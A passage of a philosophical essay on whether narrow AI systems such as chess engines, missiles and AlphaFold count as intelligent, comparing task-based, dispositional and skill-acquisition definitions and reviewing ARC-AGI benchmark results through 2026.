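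Engineers routinely test a missile's guidance computer by connecting it to a simulator, which feeds it readings from a simulated target and records the commands it sends to simulated fins. The computer does exactly what it would do in flight. If the body made the missile intelligent, the computer would lose that intelligence on the test bench without any change in what it does. A body does expose a system to disturbances that the simulation's programmers did not anticipate, and coping with those is better evidence of ability than coping with a list prepared in advance. But a homing missile copes with very few of them. Its designers gave it one signal to follow and one way to respond, so anything else affects its steering only if it registers as a rotation of the line of sight.

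## Is success at one task enough?

The task view holds that success at a task is enough for intelligence. If so, a chess engine that can only play chess can still be intelligent, though its narrowness limits how intelligent it is. Definitions by Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy lend this view some support.

Minsky described the aim of artificial intelligence as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men", and the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* quotes him beside a very similar description from McCarthy. Both describe a field of research, but they easily turn into a test by which a machine counts as intelligent if it does a task that a person would need intelligence to do. Deep Blue passes because a person needs intelligence to play good chess, and AlphaFold passes because a person would need it to predict a protein's structure.

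*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017) quotes later versions of the formula from the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1990 and from the US Defense Science Board in 2016, which wrote of "tasks that normally require human intelligence". Its own examples of narrow AI include spam filters and the guidance systems of guns that shoot down incoming missiles. These guns are an awkward case for Minsky's test. Nobody could aim one by hand in the few seconds available, so it is unclear what a person would need in order to do the job.

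McCarthy's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a guide for lay readers, also defines intelligence itself, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" separates intelligence from strength and equipment. A missile needs a rocket motor to reach an aircraft, but only the work of its guidance computer would count as intelligence.

McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of various kinds and degrees, and that "Is this machine intelligent or not?" has no yes-or-no answer. Intelligence involves many mechanisms, and researchers have learned to program only some of them. A program that performs impressively using those mechanisms is "somewhat intelligent". MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood, did better than medical students and practising doctors as long as its users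 respected its limits. It could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital, death or the passage of time, so the doctor had to supply the common sense.

McCarthy supported the task view only with reservations, though. He argued that when a computer needs an enormous amount of calculation to match a person, this shows that its designers do not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He complained that chess programmers had behaved like geneticists who organise fruit fly races and breed flies to win them. On his account, two programs with identical results could differ in intelligence, whereas on a strict task view only the results count.

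### Intelligence as a disposition

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) give a more developed argument for tying intelligence to tasks. They propose that intelligence is the disposition to perform tasks successfully. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, a student who is good at mathematics has solved some problems and could also solve others they have never seen.

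The disposition has a minimum. A rock has no potential to do anything related to tennis, so it isn't even an extremely bad tennis player. Above the minimum, the disposition ranges from dismal to perfect, so someone whose pancakes are barely edible still has some disposition to make them.

Barack and Jaegle prefer to define intelligence by dispositions rather than mechanisms because different mechanisms can support the same performance. Two equally intelligent people may have quite different brains, and an animal or an artificial neural network might match a person at some task using a different mechanism. If they are right, the fact that Deep Blue does not choose its moves the way a grandmaster does is no reason to deny that it is intelligent.

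Barack and Jaegle then ask what has the disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket connected together are disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in, but none of the three has that disposition alone. The battery can produce a current, but without a socket no current reaches the bulb. Their test is to take the thing that supposedly has the disposition, unchanged, and supply the trigger. If it fails to respond because of something about itself, then it either lacks the disposition or is only part of the system that has it.

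They apply the test to three imaginary men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto sets out from his hotel in Manhattan for the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but he gets there eventually because the streets form a regular grid. Notto has written directions in a notebook and arrives far more reliably. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods and can only wander at random. The three men have the same impairment but different surroundings and equipment. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to a larger system, which they call an agent-in-context. In Notto's case, that system includes the man, the notebook and the street grid.

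An obvious objection is that needing something does not make it part of you. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle call this problem profound, and they respond by including only surroundings that matter for the type of task in question and not for tasks in general. Otto needs oxygen to find the museum, but he would also need it to play tennis or do sums, so the rule excludes oxygen from the system while including the street grid. They admit that this rule will not decide every case.

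The argument extends from contexts to tasks because changing the context can change the task. For example, a mathematics exam that allows calculators calls on different skills from one that doesn't. If only agents-in-contexts are intelligent, and each context involves particular tasks, then nothing is intelligent in general. On this view, "A is intelligent" is shorthand for "A in context X is intelligent", where X is a setting in which A performs a large set of tasks. Even a broad battery of tests for AI systems measures only the specific task of scoring well on that battery.

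This supports the case for calling narrow systems intelligent. If Barack and Jaegle are right, Kasparov depends on a suitable context just as a chess engine does, so the common objection that someone has to give the engine the position in the right format applies to him too. On their view, "Deep Blue is intelligent" and "Kasparov is intelligent" are both incomplete until we specify a context, though Kasparov is intelligent in many more contexts than Deep Blue.

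The theory has some uncomfortable results. Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a Stone Age craftsman who spent many years learning to make hand axes, with George, who lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated tool factory. The factory runs only a little less efficiently when George's attention wanders. George's tools are far better than Fred's, so George in his factory is the better toolmaker. But people who ask which man is cleverer usually want to know what each contributes, and the theory makes that hard to state.

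Barack and Jaegle also say in a footnote that a healthy hiker in Wotto's position could learn to find the way by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. Both are in the same woods, so the hiker's advantage must be internal. It is an ability to cope with an unfamiliar place that the hiker can use again in the next one, and people who hold the adaptation view would say that this ability is what "intelligence" means. Barack and Jaegle could reply that learning to read the woods is one more task, at which the hiker-in-the-woods succeeds. That reply is consistent, but it means that some tasks matter much more than others, because success at them leads to success at many more.

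### Are people specialists too?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2026) claims that human beings, the standard example of general intelligence, are in fact specialists. If this is true, it gives the task view some indirect support.

They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for any occupation they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They argue that both reasons are circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then holds up humans as the model of it. Evolution made us good at surviving in a physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard. Computers have found chess easier than walking, a pattern known as Moravec's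 paradox.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. They ask whether he is any good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, but it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays far better. So Carlsen is good for a human, but humans are bad at chess. LeCun had made the same point more bluntly on a podcast in late 2025 ("We suck"). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he explained that people lack the memory to explore the branching tree of possible moves.

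The example shows that the best human performance can be poor by a wider standard, but not that people are specialists in the way a chess engine is. Carlsen plays chess poorly compared with a machine, but he can also hold a conversation and find a chessboard in a room. To conclude that people are not general, Goldfeder and colleagues need a claim about the whole range of possible tasks, and they use mathematics to argue for it.

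### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorem for search and optimisation in 1997. It concerns methods that look for a good solution by checking one possibility after another. Suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. The first box you open holds a prize in four of them. In two others you find your first prize in the second box you open, in one you find it in the third, and in one there is no prize. These numbers stay the same whatever order you choose, even if you let each result decide which box to open next, so no strategy is better than any other over all eight arrangements.

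The general theorem covers any finite set of possibilities and any finite set of values that they might have. Let a and b be two search methods that never check the same possibility twice, and let d be a particular sequence of results from m checks. Then

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible function f, meaning every way of assigning values to possibilities. If method a does better than b on some functions, it must do worse on others by an amount that exactly makes up for it.

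The theorem's result depends on giving every function equal weight. If you learn that the prize is usually in the left-hand box, some strategies become better than others. Real problems nearly always contain such regularities, but almost all of the functions in the theorem contain none. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2^1024 possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer based on them, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no description much shorter than the full list of 1,024 answers. Failing to learn such a rule, except by memorising the list, hardly makes a system less intelligent, but the theorem gives this failure the same weight as failing to learn a rule that matters.

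The theorem therefore proves that no method can beat the others without some assumption about the problems it will be used on. It does not rule out one system being good at all the tasks people care about, since those tasks are a tiny and highly patterned selection. It also does not prove that a specialist must beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.

Goldfeder and colleagues reach that last conclusion by rephrasing the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so it will do worse than one that concentrates on a few. This argument is reasonable, but the theorem does not involve a limit on energy. The argument also assumes that work on one task does little to help with the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, though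 it does harm when they compete for the same parts of a network.

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) cite Stein's paradox, a statistical result that counts against their own position. In its standard form, the paradox concerns estimating three or more unrelated averages from noisy measurements. One method that uses all the measurements together has a lower expected total error than estimating each average separately, whatever the true values are. The result doesn't contradict "no free lunch", because it assumes that the noise follows a known pattern. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that learning from everything at once may require far more computation, and that some of the data may be private or malicious.

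### General or universal?

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X to LeCun's podcast remarks, accusing him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted that "no free lunch" forces any finite system to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared such a system to a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation, and said that human brains and today's large AI models approximate one. He also found it amazing that humans invented chess at all, and that Carlsen can play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

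Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused universal intelligence with general intelligence. They use "universal intelligence" to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, while Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task. They hold that humans can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

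Each side's main argument seems to prove too much. A laptop running a chess engine is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody calls the engine general for that reason. A machine that can run any program cannot necessarily find the program it needs. Hassabis says that brains can learn anything computable, which is a stronger claim than saying they can compute it, and the comparison with Turing machines does not establish the stronger claim. The condition about memory also matters, because a person could follow any of those 2^1024 rules by writing the answers in a notebook and looking them up. The generality would then belong to the person and the notebook together, much as the ability to navigate belonged to Notto together with his.

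Goldfeder and colleagues' argument goes too far in the other direction. Carlsen and Deep Blue both cover almost none of the possible functions, so this measure cannot distinguish them. Yet Carlsen can learn a new card game in an evening and Deep Blue cannot. Anyone who thinks this difference is irrelevant to intelligence needs to argue for that directly. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a stronger argument here than the comparison with Turing machines, because whoever invented chess was not performing an existing task.

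Goldfeder and colleagues would not call a chess engine intelligent simply because it wins. They want AI researchers to pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of general intelligence. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything people do, and could also learn to do useful things that people cannot. They measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. LeCun is even more explicit in a post described in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, where he says that intelligence shows itself in solving new problems without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge and learned skills do not count. The 2026 paper therefore supports the task view only in part. It argues against the idea that intelligence has to be general, but it replaces generality with adaptability, which a chess engine also lacks.

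### Useful without being intelligent

A separate argument for narrow systems is that they are better to have. El-Mhamdi and colleagues make this case mainly on safety and engineering grounds. Developers train large models on mixed material from all over the web, which makes private or malicious data harder to find and remove. A larger input window gives attackers more room to get around a model's restrictions. Engineers can test a small specialised component separately, sometimes prove mathematically that it does what it should, and give it access only to what it needs, so that a break-in does limited damage. Old economic arguments also support specialisation. In Adam Smith's pin factory, for example, dividing the work into eighteen operations greatly raised output. Too much specialisation brings human workers boredom and a loss of meaning, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that software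 does not suffer from either.

All of this may be true without making any narrow system intelligent. One of their own examples is SHA-256, a function that turns any piece of data into a short code, which changes if the data changes even slightly. It does only this, cryptographers have studied it for decades, and nearly all modern software relies on it. It is about as useful as a narrow system can be, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Usefulness doesn't show that AlphaFold is intelligent either. Much of its value comes from biologists' need for protein structures. If they lost interest, the program would be worth much less but would be just as intelligent.

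Money is an even worse measure. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated an AI system as "general" if it brought in hundreds of billions of dollars. They point out that by this standard Aladdin, software the investment company BlackRock used to manage $21.6 trillion in assets in 2020, would probably be more general than any language model.

### The circle in Minsky's definition

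Minsky's formula explains artificial intelligence by using the word "intelligence", so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know what intelligence is. A defender can say that the formula was never meant to explain the word. We can call a lamp's light artificial by comparing it with daylight, without a theory of what light is. Similarly, we can agree on which activities take intelligence in people and then look for machines that do the same things.

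Judging a machine's intelligence by its success at one task works only if the task is as good a sign of intelligence in a machine as it is in a person. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* says that the standard formulas "duck the question" of whether it is. McCarthy gives the example of IQ tests that ask a child to repeat a string of digits. Children who can repeat long strings tend to do well at other intellectual tasks, perhaps because the test shows how much information they can handle at once. The task is trivial for even the simplest computer, which can do it without any of the other abilities that usually accompany a child's success and make it informative.

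One might reply that repeating digits only correlates with intelligence and never required it, but Gelernter can say the same about arithmetic and chess. If every success by a machine shows that the task did not require intelligence, no machine can ever qualify as intelligent, and defenders of AI complain that their critics keep changing the standard. A textbook by Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight, which De Spiegeleire and colleagues quote, defines the field as getting computers to do whatever humans still do better, so the standard changes with each success. That is a sensible goal for researchers, who should move on once they have solved a problem, but it would be an absurd test of intelligence, because Deep Blue would have stopped qualifying when it beat Kasparov.

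Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, described how most people avoid concluding that such machines think. They agree that computers do many things that a person would have to think to do, but call the result "a superficial imitation of human intelligence". This description is hard to apply to arithmetic, because a calculator that imitates addition and always gets the right answer is adding.

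### Calculators, thermostats and tables of answers

Barack and Jaegle's definition avoids circularity, because neither "task" nor "success" presupposes the idea of intelligence. But without that idea, the definition doesn't restrict which tasks count. A thermostat is very good at keeping a room warm, and a calculator is very good at adding, so both would count as intelligent.

The worst case is a table of answers. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, define skill in a way that makes the trouble clear. For each input that a system might receive, rank the possible outputs by how close they bring it to its goal. The system is skilled if it reliably picks outputs near the top of the ranking. For a small enough task, a programmer could store the best output for every input, and the program would then be perfectly skilled while only looking things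 up. Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that such a system has no intelligence. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table big enough to hold a conversation.)

Researchers have compiled tables that give the result of best play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and many chess engines can use them. Once few enough pieces remain, an engine can look up the answer instead of searching, and its play becomes perfect. A strict task view therefore implies that the engine becomes more intelligent when it stops working out its moves.

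Supporters of the task view can reply that intelligence comes in degrees. McCarthy's "somewhat intelligent" suggests this, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia treat intelligence as a continuous quantity, some of which chess engines and language models have. A thermostat could then have a tiny amount, which seems harmless. But it is hard to say what the scale measures. If it measures success at the task, a calculator is far more intelligent at arithmetic than any mathematician. To rank the calculator near the bottom, we have to give more weight to harder tasks, and then we have to decide what makes a task hard. If we go by how hard people find it, long division outranks crossing a cluttered room, although Moravec's paradox suggests that crossing the room takes more complex machinery. If we go by the amount of computation instead, brute-force chess programs score highly because they compute so much,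 which McCarthy considered a sign that something was missing.

Barack and Jaegle's minimum does not exclude the thermostat or the calculator either, because both do their tasks nearly perfectly. It excludes the rock because the rock cannot play tennis at all.

Their remark about the mathematics student is more promising. The student can solve unfamiliar problems, while a lookup table has no answer for an input that isn't listed. But a calculator can also add two numbers that nobody has added before, because a short, known rule covers every case. No such rule leads straight from a chess position to the best move, or from a sequence of amino acids to the shape of a protein, so a chess engine has to compare alternatives and AlphaFold has to rely on patterns extracted from examples. That suggests a stricter condition, shown in the last column.

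| System and task | Can do the task at all | Handles cases that nobody listed | Has to manage without a short, known rule for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, playing tennis | No | No | – |
| Table of chess endings | Yes | No | No, it looks up the answer |
| Thermostat, heating a room | Yes | Yes, within its range | No |
| Calculator, adding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heat-seeking missile, intercepting | Yes | Yes | No, it follows a steering rule |
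| Chess engine, choosing a move in mid-game | Yes | Yes | Yes, it searches |
| AlphaFold, predicting a structure | Yes | Yes | Yes, it uses learned patterns |

The condition in the last column puts the line roughly where many people would want it, with the chess engine and AlphaFold on one side and the thermostat, the calculator and the simple missile on the other. But if a mathematician found a short rule for perfect chess, a program that used it would beat every existing engine and yet, by this condition, be no more intelligent than a calculator. Most people would probably accept that, but a supporter of the strict task view cannot, because the program would be the best chess player of all.

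## Is intelligence a skill or the ability to acquire skills?

On the adaptation view, a program that plays perfect chess by following a short rule is not intelligent, but the mathematician who discovered the rule is. Skill matters only as evidence of how the player acquired it. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, develops this idea in detail in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arguing that engineers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task.

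One way to give a system skill is to build the necessary knowledge into it. In the 1960s the computer scientist Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out how to solve such puzzles, so the program's answers were evidence of his intelligence. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper someone uses to write down a proof.

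The other way is to supply more training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and treat any new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations it would play superbly, but it would still be unable to play any other game. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which played the online battle game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a reduced version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

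Chollet ranks systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A noughts-and-crosses program that has examined every possible game is at the bottom. It faces no uncertainty, so it does not generalise at all, and neither does a sorting program that has been proved correct. The next level is systems that handle new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would rank above these. People are at the top because they can take up tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done before. For the higher levels, the situation must also be new to the system's developers, since otherwise they could have prepared the system for it.

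### Skill per unit of information

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how hard it was to generalise. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over the tasks in the scope of [ value of the skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

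Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The "solution" to a task is the shortest program that performs it to the required standard. The terms then have these meanings:

- Scope is the set of tasks over which one measures the system. It includes only tasks that the system can learn and that whoever is measuring cares about.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a chess learner pays almost nothing for also containing an encyclopaedia of botany.
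- Experience is the information that training offers, counted at each step if it is relevant and still new to the learner. A learner that fails to absorb something and has to meet it again is charged for it twice.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have handled the training perfectly.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but this rule fails if the next number, −0.1, is "true". A longer program that stored both earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the information needed for new cases is missing from the shortest rule that fits the old ones.

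Suppose the shortest program that plays chess at some strong level is 1,000 units long. Two learners start with just the rules, which make up 100 units, so each has priors of 0.1. One reaches the level after 1,000 games and the other after a million, and they then play equally well. Practice exposes the fast learner to 900 units of relevant new information, or 0.9 times the solution's length. The slow learner misses most of the information in each game, so it is exposed to 9,900 units in total, or 9.9 times the solution's length. Let the generalisation difficulty be 0.5 for both. A third system is a finished engine whose programmers built in the whole solution.

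| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score, if the skill has a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 10.0 = 0.05 |
| Finished engine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 1.0 = 0 |

The fast learner scores ten times as high as the slow one, although they play equally well, and the finished engine scores zero however often it wins. The slow learner played a thousand times as many games, but the gap in scores is smaller because a game that only repeats what a learner has already absorbed doesn't count against it. Giving both learners the same difficulty favors the slow one, since a program that handled a million games perfectly would probably contain more of the solution than one that handled a thousand.

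Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that performs a given task. Chollet hoped for workable approximations, and in the meantime recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and the same scope.

The formula also doesn't reward breadth. Because it takes an average, a machine measured on chess alone could outscore a person measured on everything people do. Breadth depends only on the scope someone chooses, and Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of towns, for instance, but bad at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that human tasks are the only scope we can measure meaningfully at present, and that "universal" intelligence is not a sensible goal.

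### The AI effect

Defenders of AI use the term "AI effect" for their critics' habit of changing the standard for intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, wrote that whenever someone got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss such abilities as merely mechanical to preserve humanity's distinction. A friend of the article's writer thinks AI has already reached humanlike intelligence, because most people in 1995 would have said so if they had seen today's systems.

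Chollet answers that the complaint confuses a process with its product. Since nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that could also be used to learn many other things. We can therefore safely infer that a strong human player is intelligent. We can't infer the same about a program, which may have acquired its skill in a completely different way. Deep Blue's victory demonstrated the intelligence of the people who built it rather than its own. Chollet concludes that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence except the skill of acquiring new skills across a wide range of tasks.

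This explains how people could change their minds about chess in good faith. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed the abilities people use to play chess, including planning and several kinds of learning, and many researchers expected that a champion program would need them too. Deep Blue showed that a program could win without them. Researchers had learned something about chess, so it was reasonable to stop treating the game as a test of general ability.

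But Chollet's answer does not justify every change of standard. He would have to accept that a machine is intelligent if it acquired new skills as efficiently as people do, and a critic who then asked for something else would be guilty of what McCorduck described.

### A missile, a self-taught player and a driverless car

The heat-seeking missile fails Chollet's test for the same reason as the finished chess engine. Engineers adapted to a new problem when they designed seekers that could reject flares, but each missile in flight had only the abilities they had given it.

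AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a harder case. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so the version that plays chess cannot play Go. Under Chollet's distinction, the trained chess player is a product of the learning procedure and is no more intelligent than any other chess engine. The learning procedure itself has a stronger claim to intelligence, because it acquired three skills with very little built-in knowledge of how to play well.

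But the procedure was inefficient, needing tens of millions of practice games for chess, far more than any human could play. Board games also suit it unusually well because a computer can simulate them perfectly and generate unlimited practice. Under that condition, Chollet says, developers can give a system as much skill as they want. In 2019 he knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted it to look for faster ways of multiplying tables of numbers, but the researchers first had to turn that problem into a game, so people still did much of the work of moving it to a new task.

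Driving counts as a single task but includes an enormous variety of situations. Chollet gives a car that could drive itself anywhere as an example of broad generalisation, the same level as the coffee-making robot. He also cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a deep learning model to learn to drive by imitation alone. Waymo's driverless cars have since become a commercial service. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune reported the incidents and the ban that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, along with Waymo's statement that no collisions or injuries resulted. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles had also found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable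 human drivers would have had.

The crash record is evidence of performance, so on the task view it is enough to show that the cars are intelligent. On the adaptation view, the freeway incidents matter more than their small number suggests. A person who had never seen police hold back traffic would still probably guess that the officers wanted everyone to stay behind them. The car had the skill to get past but apparently lacked that understanding. The cars can adapt to some extent, because they get through many situations that nobody listed in advance. Human drivers enter closed roads too, and without knowing how often each does so, we cannot tell from these incidents which adapts better. A passenger may reasonably care only about the crash record, and Chollet says that performance is the right measure when all we want from a system is that it do the specified task.

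### Two other definitions

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which emphasizes the conditions under which a system works. "Insufficient" here means that the system has limited computing power, has to respond in time, and must be open to tasks that nobody foresaw. A table of chess endings does not meet the definition because it has all the knowledge it needs. A chess engine in the middle of a game partly meets it. The engine cannot examine every continuation before its clock runs out, so its resources are insufficient, but the only task it is open to is choosing a move.

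Chollet and Wang would agree about most narrow systems, but Chollet measures how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of information, while Wang asks whether a system can keep working and adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources. A slow learner that adapts to unexpected situations could meet Wang's criterion and still score low on Chollet's measure.

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) find both definitions inadequate in *Defining intelligence*. They define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using computational algorithms. "Maximal" separates what a system can do from what it usually does, since clever people do not always use their abilities. "Novel" excludes problems the system has practised. They require tests to use a new task, the same instructions for everyone, and answers that are objectively right or wrong.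 Ideally, test-takers would not know what type of question to expect.

They object to Wang that adaptation is too broad an idea, since skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and migration is a successful adaptation even though it is partly instinctive. Tanning is a weak counterexample because Wang's definition covers only information-processing systems. Migration is a better one because a bird processes information when it navigates. Wang could reply that instinct already supplies the knowledge the bird needs, though this is less convincing when a storm has blown the bird off course.

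They argue against Chollet that learning is only one part of intelligence. In an inspection-time test, two lines appear very briefly on a screen and the subject says which is longer. Healthy adults need to see the lines for about 45 milliseconds. The test involves essentially no learning or prior knowledge, yet people who need less time tend to do better at complex reasoning, with a correlation of about −0.5. Psychologists' standard model of human abilities includes learning efficiency, but only as a modest component, measured by tasks such as remembering which name goes with which face.

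This objection depends partly on what "learning" means. Chollet uses the word to mean turning a little information into competence at something new, which takes reasoning as well as memory. Someone who works out an unfamiliar puzzle in two minutes has acquired a skill in his sense, even if they soon forget it. In practice, both definitions require the same kind of test, with problems that the person or machine has not practised.

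### Achievement, expertise and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement, which is what someone has learned to do in a particular field, and from expertise, which is exceptional performance after long practice. For example, two college students practised repeating strings of digits. Most adults can repeat about seven. After some 250 hours, one student could repeat 68 and the other 82, and the first reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such training is very specific; in another study, practice with digits did not improve people's memory for letters.

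The students show that people can have narrow skills much like those of a chess engine. They also show that novelty is hard to define. Every string of digits was new to them, just as AlphaFold can receive a protein that no laboratory has studied, but the type of problem was very familiar. Gignac and Szodorai's distinction requires the type to be new, and they give no rule for deciding when two problems are of the same type.

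They concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence. Their main reason was that developers often train systems on the material in the tests used to assess them. A model that passes a bar exam after training on thousands of bar exam questions has prepared as a law student does, and people don't generally treat the bar exam as an intelligence test.

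The verdict still fits chess engines and AlphaFold, but it no longer fits the best general models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. The model could not have learned the answer from its training material because nobody had one. It had a great deal of mathematical training, but so does any mathematician who proves a conjecture, and we don't usually call the proof mere achievement.

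### Where the ARC benchmarks stand

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. It consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of one grid turning into another according to a hidden rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or moving a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then has to construct the output for a new grid, with every cell correct. Test-takers originally had three attempts.

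The design is meant to make it hard for a system to score well through prior training alone. Each puzzle has its own rule, and 200 of the 1,000 original puzzles were kept private so that developers could not prepare for them. The puzzles also avoid language and anything people learn at school. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and shapes that people appear to be born with.

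ARC-AGI has had three versions so far. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, from the foundation that now runs the tests, describes the first two as measures of passive reasoning. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses interactive games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares how many actions the player takes on each level with how many people took when they were also new to the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

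Progress on both recent versions was very fast in 2026:

| Test | Earlier result | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | 24.03%, the winning entry in 2025 | 91.25%, the winning entry in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, best commercial models on games that are not public | 0.51% in March 2026, 7.78% in July | 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the set-up |

Yi-Chia Chen achieved the ARC-AGI-2 result and was one of four entrants who passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Winning entries have to run offline, so they cannot call a large commercial model over the internet. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden part of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again with a special set-up.

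The September figures are for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions of the harness, the software that passes each observation to the model and sends its actions back to the game. With the standard harness, the model could keep only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. With the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning between requests, condensed when it grew long, and scored 99.9%. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It did so by writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along.

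*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to the surrounding software. The software does explain the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the model also matters a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.78% in July with ARC Prize's own set-up. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, but was still far below 62.7%.

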